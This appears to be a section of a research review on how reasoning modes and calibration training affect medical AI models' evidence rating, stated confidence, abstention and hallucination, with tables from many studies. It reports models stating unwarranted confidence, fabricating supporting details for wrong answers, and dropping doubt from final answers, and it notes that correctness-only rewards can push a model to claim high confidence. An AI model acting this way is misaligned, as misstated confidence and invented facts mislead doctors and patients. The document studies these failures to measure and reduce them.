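*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test on newer models, with 194 cases based on real emergency room notes. Each case has three to five possible diagnoses and presents its findings in stages. At each stage, the model rates how the new evidence affects a diagnosis and reranks all the possible diagnoses. Two physicians rated the evidence independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so even a good model would often differ from an individual doctor.

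The study compares GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their thinking versions. In the table, agreement on ratings is a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It penalizes confusing +2 with +1 a quarter as much as confusing +2 with −2. Agreement on rankings is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order as the physicians'. The last column shows how often a model's non-zero rating matched the direction the model moved the diagnosis in its own ranking.

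| Model | Agreement on ratings | Agreement on rankings | Non-zero ratings | Consistent with own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.646 | 354 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.638 | 323 | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.636 | 418 | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.591 | 737 | 87.4% |

Thinking made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's agreement with the physicians and slightly reduced its number of non-zero ratings. Claude's thinking version gave non-zero ratings to far more findings than its non-thinking version, but its rankings matched the physicians' less well, by a statistically significant margin. This resembles the behaviour McCoy described, but it appeared in only one of the two model families. The count of non-zero ratings treats +1 and +2 alike, so it measures how readily a model's judgement changes but not whether the model tends towards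 extreme ratings.

Mehandru and colleagues also gave the models a physician's explanation of the evidence at each stage, such as a note that a fast heart rate can also reflect fever or dehydration. Agreement on ratings rose to about 0.80 for both versions of GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 70.1% to 85.6%. This may mean that the models know the relevant medicine but misjudge which findings matter. Mehandru and colleagues caution that the explanations may also have helped by pointing the models towards the right diagnosis.

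## Stated confidence on medical questions, and training to improve it

A hospital that wanted to know how confident a model was in an answer would probably ask the model. In medical tests, models usually state too much confidence and vary it too little from answer to answer. Reasoning models do better than other models in some of these tests and worse in others, and few of the tests can separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models. Developers can make stated confidence more accurate by adding a penalty for misplaced confidence to the training reward, although most of the evidence comes from mathematics and general knowledge.

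### Six models on 2,000 exam questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. The models answered each question and explained their choices. In a second prompt, Boie and colleagues showed the model the question and its answer, and asked for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). They treated the score as a percentage, calculated ECE for each specialty and averaged the results.

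The last column of the table is for comparison. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
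| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Its ECE is almost the same as its error rate, which suggests that it stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third in accuracy and had the lowest ECE, about half of what it would have been if the model had always stated 100% confidence. Its lead over GPT-5 in ECE is too small to be meaningful, because with only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.02 or more by chance.

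GPT-5 had a lower ECE than its smaller versions, and Boie and colleagues conclude that calibration improved with size in the GPT-5 family. But GPT-5 also made fewer errors, which alone lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. Compared with the ECE each model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence, the actual ECE was 40% lower for GPT-5-nano, 29% lower for GPT-5 and 20% lower for GPT-5-mini, so the larger models may not have been better at judging their own answers.

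The same problem affects the comparison of specialties. ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, but accuracy was also highest in the first and lowest in the second. Whatever the cause, a doctor should be more careful with a model's confidence on preventive medicine questions.

### Which models reasoned?

The study can't isolate the effect of reasoning because Boie and colleagues used the companies' default settings and don't mention thinking modes. The GPT-5 models and the main Gemini 2.5 models reason before answering by default, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 does so only if the user turns on extended thinking. GPT-4o has no reasoning training. If the defaults applied, the models with the best and worst calibration both answered without long reasoning.

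Among models with similar accuracy, the reasoning model GPT-5-nano had a lower ECE than GPT-4o, but GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a higher ECE than Claude. GPT-5-mini and Claude both got 88.6% of questions right. The models in each pair also differ in size and training data, and GPT-5-mini and Claude come from different developers.

The prompts make the comparison even harder to interpret. Every model had to explain its answer, so even GPT-4o wrote out some reasoning. The second prompt contained the model's answer but probably not its hidden chain of thought, so a reasoning model may have had to judge its answer without the reasoning that produced it. This prompt also didn't ask for a probability. Boie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences in ECE may come from how each model uses the scale.

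### Other medical tests with reasoning models

*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The reasoning model o1-preview had the best Brier score, 0.157, compared with 0.202 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.206 for GPT-4o. It was also the most accurate, with 81.5% of answers right. A model with that accuracy would get a Brier score of 0.151 by stating 81.5% confidence every time, so o1-preview's lead is little evidence that its confidence was lower on the answers it got wrong.

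AUROC measures more directly how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the models differed little on it. The best score was 0.626 for o1-mini, another reasoning model, followed by 0.605 for GPT-4 and 0.604 for GPT-4o. Even o1-mini's confidence was therefore a weak guide to which answers were right.

*Orthodontic Biomechanical Reasoning with Multimodal Language Models* reports an ECE of 0.15 and a Brier score of 0.21 for Claude 3.7, slightly better than o3's 0.18 and 0.23. But the researchers inferred some models' confidence from the wording of their answers, so these small gaps are weak evidence that Claude 3.7 is better calibrated.

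Another kind of test measures whether a model notices that a case doesn't support a firm diagnosis. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 missed the uncertainty when the notes suggested primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease, but did not meet its diagnostic criterion and could also have fitted autoimmune hepatitis. According to *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, R1 still had the highest accuracy of five commercial-scale models on such cases, at 0.65. The lowest was 0.45, shared by o1 and Gemini 2.0, which lacks general reasoning training. ConfiDx, a smaller model trained for this task, scored between 0.80 and 0.90, so task-specific training evidently mattered more than general reasoning training.

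Some models hardly vary their confidence. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models on photographs taken by patients. On 318 cases, each model's average confidence in its leading diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and the ratings barely changed when a case was hard. A clinic that referred cases to a dermatologist only when the model's confidence was low would miss many cases that dermatologists found uncertain.

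High confidence and high accuracy together don't prove good calibration. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini as well calibrated because most of their results were both confident and accurate. A model that is always certain but only usually right would fit the same description, even though it is overconfident.

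Medical fine-tuning doesn't reliably correct a model's confidence. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) compared MedGemma 27B with Gemma 3 27B, the model it came from, on 1,552 questions from Spain's residency exam. MedGemma was less overconfident but also less accurate, and its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than Gemma's. The study measured confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the models to state it, and none of the four models it tested reasoned at length.

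The exam deducts a third of a mark for a wrong answer, so a candidate gains by leaving a question blank only when the chance of being right is below 25%. Even the models' least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time, so abstaining never helped. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers included a clinically unsound reason for rejecting a wrong option, and the model's confidence did not predict which answers these were.

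### Does longer thinking help?

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) provides the clearest health-related evidence that longer thinking can worsen calibration. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 1,053 substances and exposures by how certain experts are that they cause cancer, from "carcinogenic" to "probably not carcinogenic". Its ratings were 15.6% too confident on average with thinking off, and 35.6% too confident with a budget of 320 thinking tokens. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to about 62%.

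Because only the budget changed, model size and training can't explain the difference. But Lacombe and colleagues measured how well the model predicts experts' confidence, not how well its confidence in its own answers matches their accuracy. A model could overstate the evidence on a chemical and still correctly report low confidence in its rating.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), a non-medical study, found that calibration improved with short chains of thought, was worst with moderate ones, and partly recovered with very long ones. It attributes this to models settling on an answer partway through and needing much more reasoning to abandon a wrong one. Extra reasoning didn't help on questions where the model's first idea was fundamentally wrong.

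*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From low to high effort, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since accuracy on these questions is zero by design, ECE equals the average stated confidence, so the models stated more confidence in their wrong answers at high effort. Confidence in right answers may also have risen, so calibration over all questions could have improved.

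When a model chooses how long to think, a longer chain of thought can be a sign of doubt. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), longer chains were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Hard questions probably caused all three, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding that a larger thinking budget can raise confidence.

Studies of whether reasoning training improves calibration on general trivia also disagree. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and found the reasoning models better calibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences on similar questions, but it averaged over whole groups of models, which could hide differences within pairs. On questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026)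 reports that asking models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to think step by step improved calibration little or not at all.

### Why a reward for correctness is not enough

An outcome-only reward does not depend on stated confidence, so it does not train a model to report doubt, and calibration can get worse. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward for correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609 and its AUROC fell from 0.584 to 0.503, which is almost chance. This may be because the algorithm reinforces everything in a successful response, including the stated confidence. If confident responses are right slightly more often, the model may learn to write "95%" after every answer, including wrong ones.

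Adding a Brier term changes the incentive. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the model states confidence $c$. The penalty is $(c-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when $c = p$. The model therefore minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right.

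A method called RLCR subtracts this penalty from the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.09, stating 60% gives 0, and stating 95% gives about −0.33. Choosing the answer most likely to be right still raises the expected reward, because stating the true probability $p$ gives $p^2$, which grows with $p$. Without the $z$ in the reward, the model could avoid any penalty by giving answers that were certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

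This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. If "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with an honest confidence label still earns more on average. A doctor would see the guess, and seeing it marked "30%" is safer than seeing it marked "95%", but only if the doctor takes the number into account.

Other penalties are also lowest when stated confidence matches the chance of being right. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a clinical agent with a reward that uses the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, whether its answer was right or wrong. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives twice the penalty of one given with 90%, whereas the Brier penalty is only about 20% larger. A logarithmic penalty may therefore suit medicine better, where the aim is to prevent errors made with near certainty.

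### CALIBER: confidence before and after thinking

Finlay and colleagues designed CALIBER to train the confidence a model states both before its chain of thought and after its answer. For each question, the model writes several responses, each with both estimates. CALIBER compares the first estimate with the share of those responses that were right, and the second with whether the response it accompanies was right.

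Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right four times. The target confidence before thinking is 40% in all ten responses. After thinking, the target is 100% for the four right responses and 0% for the six wrong ones. The model gets a Brier-style reward for each estimate, plus the usual reward for a correct answer.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, using its confidence after thinking where there are two estimates.

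| Training | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.419 | 0.584 | 0.720 |
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.789 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.149 | 0.601 | 0.546 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.296 |

On mathematics, CALIBER greatly improved both measures, and its accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of training for correctness alone. Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to report partly by its calibration on this test, so the other columns are a fairer guide.

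On GPQA, CALIBER reduced ECE by more than three-quarters but left AUROC at its level before reinforcement learning. The model learned to state lower confidence on hard science questions without getting better at identifying its errors. A larger model with 30 billion parameters improved on both measures, with ECE falling from 0.248 to 0.025 and AUROC rising from 0.626 to 0.731.

The SimpleQA result matters for medical facts that a model must recall, such as a trial's event rate. The smaller model answered only 5% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. CALIBER's ECE of 0.296 was much lower than the others, but stated confidence was still far from accuracy.

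Finlay and colleagues also tested whether each estimate needs its own target by swapping the two targets. The swapped version had a higher ECE at both model sizes on all three tests outside mathematics, none of which was medical.

### When a model never tries a low number

A model trained with a Brier reward learns only from the confidence levels it states during training. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on confidence priors, show why this is a problem for models that start out stating high confidence almost every time. The training signal for each confidence level is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states confidence below 50% in only 2% of its responses, a group of 16 responses includes such a response only about 28% of the time, so training rarely reinforces low confidence even when it would earn a higher reward.

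Training with a Brier reward lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but didn't raise its AUROC, because its stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT adds a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a new confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 40%, so right responses get 70% and wrong ones 20%. The average confidence is still 40%, but the model is trained to give right responses higher confidence than wrong ones.

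Wang and colleagues then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The model learns to state its confidence from every response but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so training doesn't reinforce bad solutions.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics ECE | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
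| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Each figure is an average over eight benchmarks. Training for correctness alone made the model slightly better calibrated on mathematics, where its accuracy also rose, but worse calibrated on general questions. CalibSFT also improved four other training methods that reward calibration. However, an ECE of 0.182 on general questions is still large, and CalibSFT, like CALIBER, was not tested on any medical benchmark. The gains were smaller outside mathematics, so a hospital couldn't assume that they would carry over to its patients.

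### Calibration training on medical questions

Medical studies have tried similar methods, mostly on questions about images. *CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a confidence term to reinforcement learning for models that reason about medical images. It reports the lowest ECE and hallucination rate among the methods compared on three benchmarks.

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) used a Brier term in fine-tuning rather than in reinforcement learning. They also trained the model on versions of each question with a black image or with different wrong options. If accuracy falls when the image is blacked out, stated confidence should fall by the same amount. Across three benchmarks, the training reduced MedGemma 4B's average ECE from 0.416 to 0.155 and raised its average AUROC from 0.549 to 0.693.

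These averages combine two very different results. On OmniMedVQA, the benchmark used for training, ECE rose slightly, from 0.146 to 0.184, but AUROC rose from 0.628 to 0.926. On MedXpertQA, where the model got less than a quarter of the questions right, ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but AUROC stayed near chance at 0.514. The model improved on MedXpertQA by becoming less confident overall, but it was still barely more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

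*From Answers to Arguments* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large drop in confident errors for a 3-billion-parameter diagnostic model trained without a calibration reward. DeepSeek-R1 wrote candidate arguments for each case, another model graded them, and the small model learned to imitate the best. It learned in three stages: gathering the facts and listing possible diagnoses, defending the leading one, and giving a conclusion with low, medium or high confidence. The comparison model learned from the same finished arguments in a single stage.

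Zhan and colleagues ran both models five times on each of 50 cases. The share of all responses that were wrong but labelled high confidence fell from 17.4% to 3.1%.

| Stated confidence | Single stage: responses | Single stage: accuracy | Three stages: responses | Three stages: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 28.5% | 111 | 14.3% |
| Medium | 101 | 33.4% | 96 | 43.8% |
| High | 67 | 35.2% | 43 | 82.2% |

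Confident errors fell partly because the three-stage model used the "high" label less often. If its 43 high-confidence responses had been only as accurate as the single-stage model's, confident errors would still have fallen to about 11%. The rest of the drop occurred because the label became more informative, since accuracy now rose steeply with stated confidence.

With only 50 cases, the size of this effect is very uncertain. Each case has five responses, which are likely to resemble one another, and the 43 high-confidence responses could come from as few as nine patients. The sample also seems to have favoured the three-stage model, whose accuracy was 5 points higher than the comparison model's on these cases but only about 2.4 points higher on the full set of 897. Zhan and colleagues don't report confident errors for the full set.

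## Matched comparisons with and without reasoning

A few studies use matched or nearly matched pairs. Some test the effect of reasoning training by comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from. Others test the effect of thinking while answering by switching it on and off in the same model.

Training models to reason and switching thinking on both had mixed effects. Training two models to imitate written reasoning made them much less likely to abstain, while other training recipes made models slightly more accurate. Switching thinking on reduced wrong answers in some models and increased them in others, often because it changed how many questions they tried to answer. Only two of the results below are medical, one from questions with the patient's details removed and one from a study of radiology images.

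### Three training recipes

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, by Yao, Liu and colleagues, groups reasoning models by training method. Some learned from worked reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, while others had only one of these stages. The table shows the accuracy of each baseline and its reasoning model on two sets of general factual questions.

| Training | Baseline → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
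|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
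| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1 distilled | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1 distilled | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distilled | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
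| Imitation only | Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distilled | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-14B base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

The gains with both stages were small, between 0.6 and 4.7 points, while each of the other eight models lost accuracy on at least one test.

Differences between the baselines make this contrast less certain. Three of the four models trained with both stages had a baseline that could already follow instructions, while the paper compares nearly all the others with raw base models. The Qwen3-32B pair is one model with thinking off and on, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of training. Yao and colleagues trained none of the models and acknowledge that a stricter test would also control the training data and the number of training steps.

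Yao and colleagues count lost accuracy as hallucination, but some of it may come from responses that never reach a valid answer. DeepMath-Zero sometimes repeated the same flawed thought until it reached its output limit. On TriviaQA, 65.6% of its responses were wrong, and 14.7% of those contained such repetition, so repetition affected about 10% of all questions ($0.147 \times 0.656 \approx 0.10$). Its accuracy had fallen by 20 points, so repetition could explain up to half of the drop. A doctor would notice a missing answer more easily than a false one.

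Higher accuracy doesn't rule out more fabrication either, as the outcome-only version of MedAgent-R1 showed after going through both training stages.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA, using the agreement among ten answers to each question as the model's confidence. ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages. It rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero, by 0.015 for the distilled Qwen2.5-14B and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B became slightly more accurate on the same test, so calibration can worsen while accuracy improves. The result for both stages together comes from only one model.

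They also argue that one-stage training erases the model's internal information about uncertainty. To test this, they trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. But nine of the ten classifier accuracies in the paper are identical to the models' own TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a copying error. The published figures therefore can't support the argument.

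### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures abstention directly, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A response also counts as abstaining if it expresses enough doubt or points out a false premise.

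Two of the reasoning models have close baselines. One is DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B. The other is s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 32B fine-tuned on written reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| R1 distilled into Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 24%, is the mean of these two percentage-point drops. Relative to each baseline, recall fell by 30% and 39%, respectively. Both reasoning models also abstained less on math and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help most.

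The test procedure may account for part of the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer" after s1.1's chain of thought to make it respond, and this cue could lead a model to answer rather than abstain. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses, but that sample came from two models without reasoning training.

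Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewards for definite answers cause the drop in abstention. Their two main pairs can't be used to test this, because both reasoning models learned by imitation, with no reinforcement learning of their own. For better evidence, they used Tülu 3, an open series of Llama models with a saved version after each training stage. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced abstention recall from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* concludes that reinforcement learning systematically reduces abstention, but the drop in Tülu was far smaller than the drop in the models trained by imitation. Tülu's training was not designed to produce very long chains of thought, so a full reasoning stage might reduce abstention more.

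The chains of thought often contained doubt that the final answer left out, and the judge found more signs of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems without indicating this. Training may be able to correct this with little data. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains.

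### Medical questions without a patient

AbstentionBench's medical questions come from MediQ. Each appears once with the full case and once with all the patient's details removed. In the second version, a model might have to choose the best treatment from a list without knowing anything about the patient.

Recall on these questions was near zero, the lowest in the benchmark. Models without reasoning training also failed, so the problem predates reasoning training. Because their scores had almost no room to fall, this result can't show that reasoning made the models worse.

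MediQ's multiple-choice format may partly explain the near-zero recall, because a list of options can make an incomplete question look answerable. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of open-ended math problems with missing information, but on only 53% of multiple-choice science questions altered in the same way. In a clinic, a doctor or patient who leaves out a detail usually doesn't supply four options, so the MediQ result may overstate the danger.

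A system prompt describing when to abstain helped reasoning and non-reasoning models across the benchmark, but asking for more thinking did not. As s1.1's limit rose from 512 to 4,096 thinking tokens, its accuracy on math and science improved while its abstention stayed level or got worse. The reasoning model o1 showed no steady trend. Its recall on science questions was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

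### Switching thinking on

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested six models on general knowledge, not medicine, with thinking on and off. The models had no search tools, and most were told to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". The hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly.

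Each table cell gives the SimpleQA result with thinking off, then on. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. For GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal setting, which used no reasoning tokens on average.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
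| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 92% → 91% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how accuracy and hallucination can rise together. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model attempts and $e$ the share of those attempts that are wrong. The hallucination figure is

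$$H = a \times e$$

With thinking off, Gemini attempted 41.7% of the questions and got 69.8% of those wrong, so the share of all questions it answered wrongly was $H = 0.417 \times 0.698 \approx 0.291$. With thinking on, it attempted 70.5% and got 68.2% of those wrong, so $H \approx 0.481$. Each answer was about as reliable as before, but Gemini attempted about 29 more questions in every 100, which added roughly 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones.

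GPT-5, by contrast, attempted more questions and still gave fewer wrong answers, because the error rate among its attempts halved. Qwen3-8B's hallucination figure fell even further, by 47 points, without any gain in knowledge, mainly because the model guessed less often with thinking on. GPT-5 mini also declined to answer far more often, although its prompt did not offer "I don't know" as an option.

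The comparison for Claude Sonnet 4 is weaker because the prompt changed along with the thinking setting. With thinking on, the prompt included an instruction to use the whole thinking budget.

The same models behaved differently on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 14.6% to 64.9% and its wrong answers from 10.4% to 15.4% of all questions. Among the questions it attempted, the error rate fell from 42% to 19%. Whether thinking made GPT-5 safer here depends on the use, because a doctor could trust a single answer more but a hospital would see more false statements over a month.

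### Thinking for longer

With thinking switched on, these models used only a few hundred reasoning tokens. Zhao and colleagues also increased the amount of thinking in 14 reasoning models and found little further gain. Raising effort from lowest to highest increased hallucination on SimpleQA by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5, this increase nearly cancels the 9.6-point drop from switching thinking on, although the model still answers far more questions correctly than with thinking off.

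On SimpleQA, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors came from questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort. In one chain of thought, it tentatively guessed that a researcher had received an award in 2005, then made up supporting details and ended "fairly sure" of the wrong year. This looks like confirmation bias, but the example doesn't prove that the invented details caused the model to answer.

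By contrast, longer thinking lowered Grok-3 mini's hallucination figure on SimpleQA by 4.4 points. In 93% of the cases where the model avoided an earlier error, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly. Jung and Gonen also found that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less about invented terms at medium effort than at low effort, so the effect of extra thinking on one model can depend on the type of question.

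Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why thinking can't recover a fact the model never learned. Let $A$ be the correct answer to question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model, and $\hat R$ its final response after any amount of thinking. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Everything in the chain of thought comes from the model, so

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

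The response can't contain more information about the answer than the model already held. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, this implies

$$\Pr(\hat R \ne A \mid c) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday the model learned nothing about in training, $I = 0$ and $m = 365$, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time. The bound also counts abstentions as failures. Once accuracy has reached its ceiling, every extra attempt therefore adds a wrong answer, which increases hallucination.

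When GPT-5 mini had a search tool, longer reasoning raised its accuracy on a set of difficult research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its hallucination figure from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised hallucination by more than 10 points. These questions weren't medical, but the results suggest that long reasoning helps more when a medical system retrieves guidelines than when it answers from memory.

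Newer models may be less sensitive to the reasoning setting. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models against an artificial world whose true state is known. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at maximum effort. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. This test isn't medical either, and its low error rates leave less room for thinking to help.

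### Radiology with thinking on and off

The closest medical comparison concerns images. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several of the researchers, including the corresponding author, work at ByteDance.

The models answered 1,192 yes-or-no questions and 1,053 open questions about scans and X-rays. They also wrote captions for 2,000 other images. The researchers scored the captions separately on the share of expected medical concepts they mentioned and on how closely their meaning matched the original captions.

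| Task | Seed1.5-VL, off → on | Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 75.9 → 76.0 | 72.1 → 72.9 |
| Open questions | 51.5 → 51.6 | 46.7 → 46.2 |
| Concepts mentioned in captions | 46.3 → 47.4 | 46.6 → 47.6 |
| Match with the original caption | 36.5 → 37.8 | 34.7 → 37.1 |

Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on the questions. Of the 1,053 open questions, Seed answered one more correctly with reasoning, and Gemini answered about six fewer. Seed took 10.5 seconds per question with reasoning and 0.8 seconds without it.

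The captions improved slightly more, and Hong and colleagues conclude that thinking helps as tasks get harder. But the two caption scores appear to come from the same captions, so they aren't independent evidence. Thinking also helped less with the open questions than with the yes-or-no ones, even though the open questions were harder.

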